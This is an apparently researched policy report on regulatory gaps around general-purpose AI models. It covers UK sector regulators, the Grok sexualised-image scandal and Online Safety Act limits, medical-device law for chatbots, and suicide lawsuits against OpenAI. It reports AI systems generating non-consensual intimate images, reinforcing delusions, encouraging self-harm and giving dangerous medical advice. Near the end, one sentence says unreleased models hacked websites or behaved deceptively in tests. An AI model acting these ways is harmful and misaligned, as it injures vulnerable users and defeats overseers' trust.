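# Regulatory gaps when one general-purpose AI model causes harm in several sectors

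## How a model can fall between regulators

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies build it into many products. "Foundation model" means nearly the same thing. The developer is the company that trains the model and supplies it to others, and a deployer is an organisation, such as a bank or a clinic, that uses it in its own product or service. Much of the law that applies to these models was written before they existed, and sector regulators apply it. Each regulator is responsible for one industry or one field of law, such as finance, medicines, communications or competition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 25 of the 101 laws, bills and guidelines it covered govern a single sector, and it describes the sectoral route as one of the two main routes.

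Suppose a developer in California supplies one model to four British organisations. A bank uses it to answer questions about mortgages, a clinic to summarise patients' records, a telecoms company to explain its contracts, and an online shop to handle returns. The developer then updates the model, and the new version tends to leave out exceptions when summarising long documents. A bank customer never hears about an early-repayment charge. A doctor reads a summary that omits a drug the patient must not take, a telecoms customer misses an exit fee, and a shopper sends back goods that the shop will not refund.

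Each of the four organisations answers to a regulator. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, can ask the bank how it tested the assistant and make it pay compensation. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can examine the clinic's software if it counts as a medical device, which depends largely on the purpose its maker claims for it. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can look into what the telecoms company tells its customers, and the Competition and Markets Authority can pursue the shop for misleading people about their rights. None of these regulators has a general power to demand the developer's test results, or to make it withdraw the update everywhere, on the ground that the model is unreliable. The competition authority comes closest, because competition and consumer law apply to the developer as they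 do to any trader, and the data protection authority can question the developer about personal data. But neither area of law is well suited to dealing with a model that tends to leave out exceptions. Standards also differ between sectors. Kaleka (2024) pointed out in *The AI Gambit* that a medical application may face strict rules while an identical system in marketing faces weak ones.

### Where a regulator's powers begin

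A regulator can act only within its mandate, which consists of the subjects, firms and powers that a statute gives it, so harm alone is not enough for it to act. The statute names an activity or a type of firm, and the regulator's powers begin only when somebody carries on that activity or is that type of firm. The line between what a regulator supervises and what it does not is called the perimeter. HM Treasury (2026), in the record of its annual meeting with the FCA on the perimeter, describes it as defining the financial activities for which a firm needs the FCA's authorisation. Government and Parliament set the perimeter, as the FCA explains in its perimeter report of March 2026. This is reasonable, because firms need to know which rules bind them and few people would want an unelected body to decide for itself what it regulates.

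Whether an activity falls inside the FCA's perimeter can depend on a small distinction. For example, a £20,000 loan to a sole trader is inside it, but the same loan to a limited company is not. Parliament gave the FCA powers over people's access to cash but not to other banking services, so the FCA has to turn down regular requests to act on access to those services. Changing the perimeter is slow. In 2018 the competition authority recommended that the FCA supervise investment consultants, who influence how large funds invest. The government dropped the plan in May 2025, although the FCA still supports it.

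Triggers of this kind work best for products with one purpose. *Regulating Multifunctionality* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) compares a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife and distinguishes two difficulties. People put the model to uses that nobody can list in advance ("use heterogeneity"), and each use brings its own risks ("problem heterogeneity"). For a tool that only classifies tumours, a regulator can define good performance and check for it. The paper's counter-example is a restaurant that uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, which is fairly harmless, and then lets the same model answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergens. A standard written for order-taking would be useless for the allergen questions.

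Coglianese and Crum conclude that no single law or regulator will be enough. They favour management-based regulation, under which a firm must draw up its own plan for finding and reducing risks, follow it, keep it current and open it to auditors. They would place that duty on developers, siding with those who think the law should regulate models and not only their uses. They argue by analogy with other industries that have varied and changing hazards. The analogy seems fairly good for the problem of foreseeing risks, but it helps less in deciding which authority would read the plans.

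### Four kinds of gap

It is worth keeping four gaps apart, because a repair for one often does nothing for another.

There is *no trigger* when an activity fits no legal definition, so no regulator's powers apply. Chatbots that help people with money are a current example. Only authorised firms may give regulated financial advice in the UK. The FCA says that someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude about a pension is not receiving regulated advice, and so cannot turn to the Financial Ombudsman or the compensation scheme if the answer is wrong. If a firm deploys a model specifically to give financial advice, the FCA thinks the service probably is regulated, so a customer could have those protections for the same answer from the same model. The sexual images that people made with the chatbot Grok raised a similar question of definition in communications law.

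The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly* reports that more than a quarter of UK consumers already trust AI tools for financial advice, often without realising that the usual protections are missing. The official, Sheldon Mills, led a review of AI in retail finance for the FCA. He thinks the boundary of regulated advice is getting harder to maintain, because a chatbot's recommendations may start to look like regulated advice once they are continuous and adapt to the user (Insurance Journal, 2026). The first recommendation in the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) is to "secure and adapt" the regulatory perimeter. Gareth Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, doubts that the current definition excludes general chatbots. If he is right, the FCA can already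 act under existing law but is choosing not to, and the problem is one of enforcement that could be fixed much faster.

*No reach* means that a regulator can act on the deployer but not on the developer. The FCA could tell the bank in the example to switch off its assistant, which would protect the bank's customers but leave the faulty update running in the clinic and the shop. The bank may also be unable to explain what went wrong, because it has neither the training data nor the developer's test results. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives two reasons why this problem is worse than it was with older AI. First, single-purpose systems were typically bespoke, and their builders kept the data and infrastructure within one country, whereas a general-purpose model easily crosses borders. Second, so many companies now depend on a few upstream suppliers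 that those suppliers have outsized influence over what anyone else can build.

Private lawsuits only partly close the gap. Coglianese and Crum list several parties who could be to blame when a model causes harm: the developer, the supplier of the training data, the firm that adapted the model, and the user who misapplied it. A claimant has to pick one and prove causation. Expert testing doesn't close the gap either, at least in Britain. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models, but only with the companies' agreement. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, complains that this work is disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The Mills Review, as PYMNTS reported, suggests strengthening the FCA's authority under the Critical Third Parties regime, a set of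 powers over outside suppliers on which the financial system depends. That could bring major AI developers within the FCA's reach, but the purpose would be to protect finance, not clinics.

In the *no total* case, the harm is small in each sector but large in sum. Say the faulty update misleads 300 bank customers, 40 patients, 500 telecoms customers and 900 shoppers. Each regulator receives a modest number of complaints and has more urgent work to do. Nobody knows that 1,740 people were misled or, more importantly, that the complaints in all four sectors have the same cause. American finance had a similar problem before the 2008 crisis. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes a system of five federal agencies that critics faulted both for duplication and for missing the risks that new financial conglomerates posed to the system as a whole. Congress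 responded in 2010 by creating the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a council of regulators that focuses on systemic risk. The evidence for AI is much thinner and is likely to stay thin, because in a real case nobody would have added up the harms.

In the remaining gap, *no initiative*, several regulators could act, but each leaves the matter to the others. For example, an AI-generated video on a social network might show a fake celebrity recommending an investment. Ofcom has duties there under online safety law, and the FCA has rules on financial promotions. The FCA names this kind of content as a potential area of overlap between regulators. Either could reasonably assume the other was dealing with it.

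### Why shared powers go unused, and why they may still be worth having

William Buzbee set out the theory behind this last gap in a 2003 article, *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons*. In the tragedy of the commons, herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from grazing one more animal while all share the damage. Buzbee applied the idea to regulators who share a problem, where the result is neglect. A regulator that takes on the problem can claim little credit, and it cannot control the other regulators, whose actions may undermine its own. If it does nothing, the public is unlikely to blame it in particular. Buzbee expects regulators to be most inclined to leave things as they are where the harm is dispersed and the regulatory framework is fragmented. Both conditions hold for a model with faults in many sectors.

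Buzbee's theory is hard to test because regulators may hold back for other reasons. HFW's *AI in financial services* reports that in January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the financial regulators for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI that, in the committee's view, exposed the public to harm. Buzbee would predict this approach, but regulators who sincerely believed their existing rules were adequate would also take it. Environmental harm from AI is a similar case. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that texts from Taiwan, India, Kenya, the UK and Brazil listed it as a risk, but that none of the twenty jurisdictions had legislated an environmental duty specific to AI. Ordinary environmental law may cover some of this harm.

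Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi see the same fragmentation but are less pessimistic about it. They prefer the phrase "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy", since agencies with neighbouring powers seldom do the same job. They distinguish arrangements in which agencies have the same function, have related functions in different sectors, have different missions but must cooperate on some task, or must all consent before anything can happen. The second, which they illustrate with American food safety, comes closest to the case of the bank, clinic, telecoms company and shop. Fifteen federal agencies are involved in food safety, with the Food and Drug Administration responsible for most foods and the Department of Agriculture for meat and poultry. Government auditors concluded in 2008 that oversight was inconsistent and coordination ineffective.

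Freeman and Rossi think that merging the agencies, the obvious solution, usually disappoints. They would rather have agencies consult one another, sign agreements and make rules jointly. Legislators and interest groups defend the agencies they know, and a merger that does go through may only move the disputes inside the new agency. The US Department of Homeland Security absorbed more than forty agencies after 2001, and disputes over jurisdiction continued.

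Overlap can also help, because a second regulator may catch what the first one misses. Freeman and Rossi imagine an offshore drilling agency that fails to enforce its safety standards, and a coast guard inspection that finds the rig unsafe anyway. Overlap can also bring in more kinds of expertise, and it makes regulatory capture harder because an industry has to capture two agencies. But Freeman and Rossi also cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argued in 2011 that when legislators give two agencies the same task, the most common result is that one of them abdicates. Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, treats the choice between lumping decisions together and splitting them up as a permanent question of government. That seems right, since nobody has a general answer to it.

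Camacho and Glicksman (2020), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, distinguish between regulators having overlapping powers and regulators coordinating with each other. Either can happen without the other, and they warn that reforms go wrong when legislators confuse the two.

Overlap and coordination between regulators have a further limit with general-purpose models. The coast guard is a good second check because its inspectors can board the rig. Two regulators who can each question only the deployer do not protect against a fault that lies with the developer. Coordination can help with the "no total" and "no initiative" gaps, where the powers or facts exist but are scattered. Because regulators cannot pool a power that none of them has, coordination can do much less about the "no trigger" and "no reach" gaps.

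### Three designs

Governments have tried three main ways of dealing with these gaps.

In a coordination forum, regulators share information and align their positions while each keeps its own powers. The UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, for instance, brings together the regulators for finance, communications, competition and data protection. The forum is part of a policy of leaving AI to existing regulators. In a November 2025 statement to Parliament, reproduced in Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, a minister, Baroness Lloyd, described this policy as "a context-specific approach".

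A lead regulator is a single authority that the law makes responsible for directing or coordinating the other regulators on AI. Sector regulators still supervise their own firms. In some versions, the lead regulator also has residual jurisdiction, which is the power to act where no other regulator has authority.

A horizontal statute is a law that applies to AI in whatever sector it is used. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which Computer Weekly's *The AI regulation gap* contrasts with Britain's reliance on sector regulators who apply non-statutory principles. Such a statute can place duties directly on developers, and because it has to be enforced, it often comes with a lead regulator or a forum.

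## Grok's sexual images and the limits of the UK Online Safety Act

Britain's policy of leaving AI to existing regulators was severely tested in January 2026. Grok is a general-purpose chatbot from xAI, one of Elon Musk's companies. CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* describes a version built into Musk's social network X. Grok is also available through its own website and app. On X, anybody could reply to a stranger's photograph, tag @Grok and ask it to alter the picture, and the result appeared publicly beneath the original. Around the turn of the year, a great many people asked it to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis or undressed.

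### How many images

In one of the first systematic counts, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the non-profit research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned @Grok and 20,000 images that it generated between 25 December and 1 January. Of the images, 53% showed people in minimal attire, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. The group's policy brief, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), adds that the sample was not filtered by content, so it reflects Grok's ordinary output on X that week, not just the images that drew complaints. About 95% of the mentions were replies to other people's posts.

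AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that about 2% of the images showed someone who looked 18 or younger, based on age estimates by Google's Gemini model. That figure includes images of them in any clothing, so it is not a count of child abuse images.

In a later study, *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) examined about 50,000 conversations in which users asked Grok for images and found that roughly 3% produced a non-consensual intimate image. This is much lower than the figure for "minimal attire", probably in large part because that category also includes invented people and users' pictures of themselves. The 3% is more useful to a regulator because the legality of such an image of an adult usually depends on consent. The New York Times (2026) analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January, and 3% of those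 would be nearly 16,000. The targets were mostly women, and many were not celebrities.

AFP reported an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok had made millions of sexualised images of adult women and 23,000 of children in two weeks. The estimates use different definitions and methods, so they are hard to compare, but all indicate large-scale abuse.

### What X changed, and where

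X's first response put the responsibility on users. Its Safety account warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). When AFP asked xAI for comment, it received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies."

Ofcom contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain how it was protecting British users. X replied in time, and xAI responded that Friday (Ofcom, 2026). The same day, X restricted some of the image features to paying users, which Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* called a minor step. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January.

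X then announced stronger limits. Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and X would block users from creating such images wherever they were illegal (Simmons & Simmons, *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*). Ofcom welcomed the change on 15 January but kept its investigation open.

The limits had a clear effect on X. When AI Forensics repeated its count for 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10%. But *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), AI Forensics' update, found that people could still make images that were far more explicit on Grok's own website and app. The New York Times found that the restrictions did not cover the website or app, so users could still make sexual images in private.

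X may have fixed the problem only on its own platform because Ofcom could regulate that part, but the images there were also public and therefore far more embarrassing for the company. Either way, the women in the private images are left without help.

Reuters tested whether Grok would still sexualise photographs. In a second batch of 43 prompts, Grok did so 29 times. Reporters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which all declined to produce any images. So a company could build a capable chatbot that refused these requests.

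### The same model, two legal answers

On 3 February Ofcom (2026) announced that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it is a user-to-user service, a search service, or a service that publishes pornographic content.

Section 3 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* defines a user-to-user service as one on which a user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared. A service qualifies if it has a function for sharing, even if nobody uses it. X plainly qualifies, so it must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds, and remove illegal content swiftly once it knows about it. It must also reassess the risk before making any significant change to the service, and giving every user a public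 image editor looks like a significant change.

In the separate app, a person makes an image in a private conversation with the chatbot, so other users may never see it. Ofcom says that an image people can share with other users of the chatbot would be in scope, but one that stays in a one-to-one conversation is not user-generated content as the Act defines it.

A chatbot can also qualify as a search service if it searches several websites or databases to answer a question, as many now do. The illegal-content duties then apply only to what people encounter in or through search results. They do not generally cover images that the model creates without searching the internet, so the Act can apply to a chatbot but leave its most harmful output unregulated.

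The remaining route is the Act's rules on pornography, which do apply to Grok. They only require the provider to use highly effective age checks to keep children away from the material. A company could comply in full and still let an adult undress a colleague's photograph. In February Ofcom was still questioning xAI about the risks of its service and considering whether to investigate its age checks.

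Ofcom had already published the same test in *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) on 18 December, a week before the AI Forensics sample begins.

The gap was in the provider's duties, not in users' criminal liability. It was already an offence to possess sexual images of children, including artificial ones, or to share an intimate image of an adult without consent. On 6 February it also became an offence to create or request such an image of an adult. But xAI still had no duty under the Online Safety Act to stop its model from generating such images of adults for users of the app.

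Even for X, the Act's application is less certain than it looks. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider itself controls is regulated content. The Act treats a bot as a user only if the provider does not control it, so X might argue that @Grok's posts are X's own content and not a user's. But the Act also counts content that a user generates with an automated tool, which fairly describes an image made by telling Grok to alter a photograph. Ofcom has published the view that AI-generated content which users share on a social network is user-generated content like any other. The case for treating these images as user content seems stronger, though X has a clear incentive to contest it.

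This is mainly a "no trigger" gap, as described in the previous section. Ofcom could question xAI and get answers, but creating an image in a private chat fitted none of the legal definitions. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, the legal scholar Rei-Anderson (2026) thinks even "loophole" understates the problem. Parliament designed the Act to limit the spread of harmful content, but a chatbot can do harm by generating that content, before it spreads.

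### Where Ofcom's case stands

Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and can require it to remedy the harm. In the most serious cases of continuing non-compliance, Ofcom can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site. Before deciding, it must show X its provisional findings and hear its reply, and it warned in February that such investigations typically take months.

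By 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice. Its update that day, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts without verified ages could still see pornography on X under specific conditions. X corrected the fault, which was not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom then set aside the questions about children's risk assessments and safety duties without making findings, although it may return to them if new information appears. It promised a further update before the end of the year.

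Narrowing the case is a sensible way to finish it sooner. But X changed Grok within about ten days of Ofcom's first contact, long before any finding. Pressure from Ofcom, public outrage and the threat of action in other countries may each have contributed, and the sequence of events doesn't show how much each one mattered.

### What other authorities could do

Data protection law gave British regulators their most direct way to act against xAI. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) opened an investigation of both X and xAI on 3 February, the same day Ofcom explained the limits of its own powers. According to Ofcom, the ICO's investigation covers both Grok's development and its deployment. The ICO is examining whether the companies processed personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful manipulated images. A photograph of an identifiable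 woman is personal data whether or not a second user sees the altered version, so the distinction that stopped Ofcom matters much less here. However, data protection law would be poorly suited to other chatbot harms, such as encouragement to suicide.

The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. Its main instrument is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms such as X to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* found that Grok continued to produce non-consensual images throughout the study period, which suggests a persistent risk rather than a brief lapse. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Germany's media minister, Wolfram Weimer, accused Grok itself of violating the DSA. But the Act's platform duties fit X better than they fit a private conversation with a separate app, so European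 platform law has a weakness similar to Britain's.

Irish regulators have a role because X's European company is based in Dublin. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (2026), Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish online safety regulator, became involved in the week before Ofcom opened its case. Coimisiún na Meán supervises smaller platforms under the DSA, but only the European Commission enforces the systemic-risk duties of the largest platforms. The Irish Data Protection Commission is X's lead regulator under EU data protection law, and in February it opened an inquiry into the Grok images.

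In the United States, state attorneys general can use consumer protection law and state statutes on intimate images, and California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI in January. These laws apply only when their own definitions are met. Reuters noted that images of full nudity or explicit sex acts could fall under the federal "Take It Down" law or similar state statutes, but its reporters did not ask Grok for such images and Grok did not produce any in their tests. An image that puts a real woman in a bikini may be humiliating but not covered by such a statute.

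Some governments acted faster and more bluntly. Indonesia blocked Grok but restored access within weeks. India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content, review Grok's technology and governance, and report back. French officials widened an existing investigation of X to include deepfakes. A government can block Grok without determining which version made an image, but a block also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot for something harmless. British law makes a block much harder to obtain, partly because of its effect on freedom of expression.

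### Changing the law

The British government moved quickly at first, promising on 16 February to bring chatbot providers under the Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content (Lewis Silkin, *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks*, 2026). Two weeks later, ministers proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill. *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (2026), which describes the amendment, acknowledges that the Act applies unevenly to generative AI. The Act does not cover a service that draws only on its underlying model and has no sharing function.

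The bill became law on 29 April. Platforms must now remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of notification and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* describes a new criminal offence of developing or supplying chatbots that generate certain prohibited content. The offence applies directly to the maker, but a prosecutor has to prove it after the fact, whereas a regulator could require precautions in advance.

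The new law gives ministers a power over chatbots in general but leaves the details for later. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use it. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reports that ministers want a new category of AI services under Ofcom, and that they have decided to close the gap and are asking how. The proposals also cover image, video and audio generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. Providers would have to assess how likely their chatbot or generator is to create illegal material and reduce that risk, or face the same maximum fines as social networks.

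The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations in Parliament later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). Until those regulations take effect, a standalone chatbot that neither searches nor lets users share content remains outside the illegal-content duties. Changing one definition will have taken more than a year, even though the government was eager to act and the scandal was highly public.

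The EU has banned "nudification" apps through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that added the ban to the AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The AI Act's prohibitions concern the supply and use of AI systems, so they apply whether or not one user shares an image with another. The ban is therefore better suited than platform law to images that people create in private. However, it deals with one kind of abuse, while the British proposals cover illegal content more broadly, including fraud and terrorist material.

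### Free speech and private conversations

PoliticsHome's *Ofcom Launches Formal Investigation Into X Over Alleged Grok Sexualised Imagery* (2026) reports that Musk accused Britain of wanting to suppress free speech. Sky News quoted a speaker at a London news conference who made a more moderate version of the argument. He disliked the image feature but preferred talking to the company, and he feared that action against Grok would lead to further suppression of speech.

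Ofcom responds that it does not tell platforms which posts to remove, and that the Act does not require them to restrict what people in other countries see. This response is fairly convincing for the images at issue in January. Sharing an intimate image without consent was already a crime, and a social network that provides a tool for making such images has a weak case that it merely hosts other people's speech. A court order to block all of X would be harder to justify, because it would stop millions of users who had done nothing wrong from posting there.

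The objection becomes stronger as the law expands to cover chatbots in general. Critics have questioned the broad power that ministers obtained. According to Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms*, the amendment would let ministers change any provision of the Online Safety Act in relation to illegal AI-generated content. Rei-Anderson worries that providers might start monitoring individual conversations to comply, and that a site such as Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download, could hardly assess every model for possible illegality. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, a briefing for MPs, describes a wider disagreement between those who think the Act already threatens privacy and free expression and those who want it strengthened, partly because of AI.

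How far the regulations intrude on users' privacy will depend on what they require. The government argues that harm from chatbots is hard to find because it happens in private, sometimes over hours of conversation, and that argument could become a reason to read what people type. Requiring developers to test a model before release and make it refuse certain requests would intrude far less. Rival chatbots turned down Reuters' prompts, which suggests that such a requirement is practicable, at least for sexual images of real people.

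## Chatbots that give medical and mental health advice

Ofcom's powers over Grok's images depended on whether one user could see what another had made. Medical regulators' powers over software depend instead on the purpose its maker intends. A company that builds an app to assess symptoms usually has to satisfy a medical regulator, but a company whose general chatbot assesses the same symptoms usually doesn't.

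### The intended purpose test

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), an FDA briefing for an advisory committee, quotes the main part of the statutory definition, which covers an article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in their cure, treatment or prevention. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies a similar test. Its *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* describes a device as something that its maker intends for a medical purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation takes the same approach, and its preamble adds that general-purpose software is not a medical device, even when people use it in a healthcare setting.

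This test makes sense because it gives the regulator one definite use to check, as with the tool that only classifies tumours. It also rightly spares a maker of kitchen knives from needing medical approval just because a surgeon might use one.

A disclaimer does not always prevent a chatbot from counting as a medical device. In the EU, a product's purpose depends on its label, its instructions and the maker's promotional material. In the US, it depends on the seller's "objective intent", which the FDA can infer from the product's design, distribution and advertising. The MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) says that a general model is unlikely to be a medical device if its developer makes no medical claims. It probably is one if somebody adapts it for medicine or claims that it has a medical use.

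Suppose a start-up sells a symptom checker built on a large developer's model, and the developer also offers that model to the public as a general chatbot. A woman tells the symptom checker and the chatbot that her chest has felt tight since she changed her blood pressure tablets. Both advise her to wait until Monday, which could be dangerous.

The start-up advertises its app as a way to find out what is wrong, so the app has a diagnostic purpose. US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle if it is unrelated to disease, and some software that supports clinical decisions if the user is a health professional. Neither exclusion covers the start-up's app, so it is a device. In the EU, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment normally needs an independent assessment before sale. The start-up would also have to monitor the app and report serious incidents.

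The developer markets its chatbot for writing, coding and answering questions. Its terms may also forbid medical use. In November 2025, Law360 reported that OpenAI's updated policy barred people from using its products for advice that requires a professional licence. If the developer makes no medical claim, the chatbot probably has no medical purpose, and the legal analysis ends before anyone considers whether the answer was dangerous. The woman's protection therefore depends on which app she used.

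OpenAI came closer to offering a medical device in January 2026, when it introduced ChatGPT Health, a feature for health questions. The company says the feature supports medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Martin (2026), a student fellow at Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center, argues that it is still an unregulated medical device, because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms and referral. This argument is stronger for ChatGPT Health than for ordinary ChatGPT, because a company that offers a health feature should expect people to describe their symptoms to it.

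The FDA has not made the boundary much clearer. It revised its guidance on wellness products and clinical decision software in January 2026, and its commissioner presented the changes as a way to promote AI innovation. But *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) points out that neither document specifically mentions AI. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) says that many developers call their chatbots wellness or companionship tools to avoid classification as medical devices, although people regularly use them for mental health whatever the label.

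### How many people ask, and what happens when they do

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. In October 2025, when it had about 800 million weekly users, it estimated that 0.15% of them had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is roughly 1.2 million people a week. Neither figure measures harm, since people in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and some may get useful help.

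The quality of chatbots' medical advice is hard to measure, because a model that does well when tested alone may not help the people who use it. A team led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors, and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek care. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any method they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and they did not always recognise the right suggestion when the model gave it.

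The models in that study, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. The result is still a good reason to test health chatbots with real users. Medical device law can require this testing, but developers of general chatbots can skip it.

Researchers at Dartmouth trained Therabot, a purpose-built mental health chatbot, on material written by experts. In a randomised trial with 210 adults, people who used it improved more than those on a waiting list. Earlier versions trained on support forums and therapy transcripts gave unsafe or ineffective responses, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). At the same meeting, the researchers William Agnew and Desmond Ong presented evidence that general-purpose models can reinforce delusions and give dangerous guidance to people who mention suicide.

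### The lawsuits over suicides

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025 at age 16, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. OpenAI responded in November that any harm resulted from misuse of ChatGPT, including "unintended" and "unforeseeable" use, and that the chatbot had repeatedly urged Raine to seek help.

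Many more cases followed, and in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) describes eight of the claims, five of them over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July, and that lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

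In another October suit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the drug that was keeping her alive. They say this amounted to practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

The courts have decided little so far, despite the number of cases. A judge in San Francisco has coordinated the cases there and appointed lead lawyers. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a suit over the suicide of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had killed his mother, while a related state case went ahead (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)). None of these orders decides whether ChatGPT caused a death.

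An earlier case against another company, Character.AI, went a little further. It concerned a 14-year-old boy who had become attached to one of the company's companion chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of his mother's claims proceed and treated the app as a product when considering the claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury weighed the evidence.

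Product liability can apply to a developer without any finding that its chatbot is a medical device. American courts often expect makers to guard against misuse they could reasonably foresee, so OpenAI's defence that the use was "unforeseeable" is important. The company's estimate of 1.2 million people a week makes that defence difficult in future cases, but OpenAI published it six months after Raine died. The families will have difficulty proving causation, because many things contribute to a suicide.

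### What the authorities have done

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers in most industries, can question developers directly. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. It used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose. The orders did not require the companies to change their products.

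FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that he expected to publish the study in 2027. He wanted to understand the market before suing anyone, and then to rely on existing law against deceptive and unfair practices. That is a reasonable way to avoid bad rules, but at least 20 wrongful death cases were already in the courts when he spoke.

The FTC took a firmer step on 14 October, when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas, which can lead to litigation. Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, reports that the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The investigation followed incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, so it isn't mainly about health advice. The marketing documents could still be useful for assessing health chatbots if they show what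 the companies promised about safety.

On the same day, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging, and that the chatbot then reinforced users' delusions and gave dangerous medical advice (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026)). OpenAI points to its parental controls and protections for teenagers, and says no system can be perfect. Florida had sued in June.

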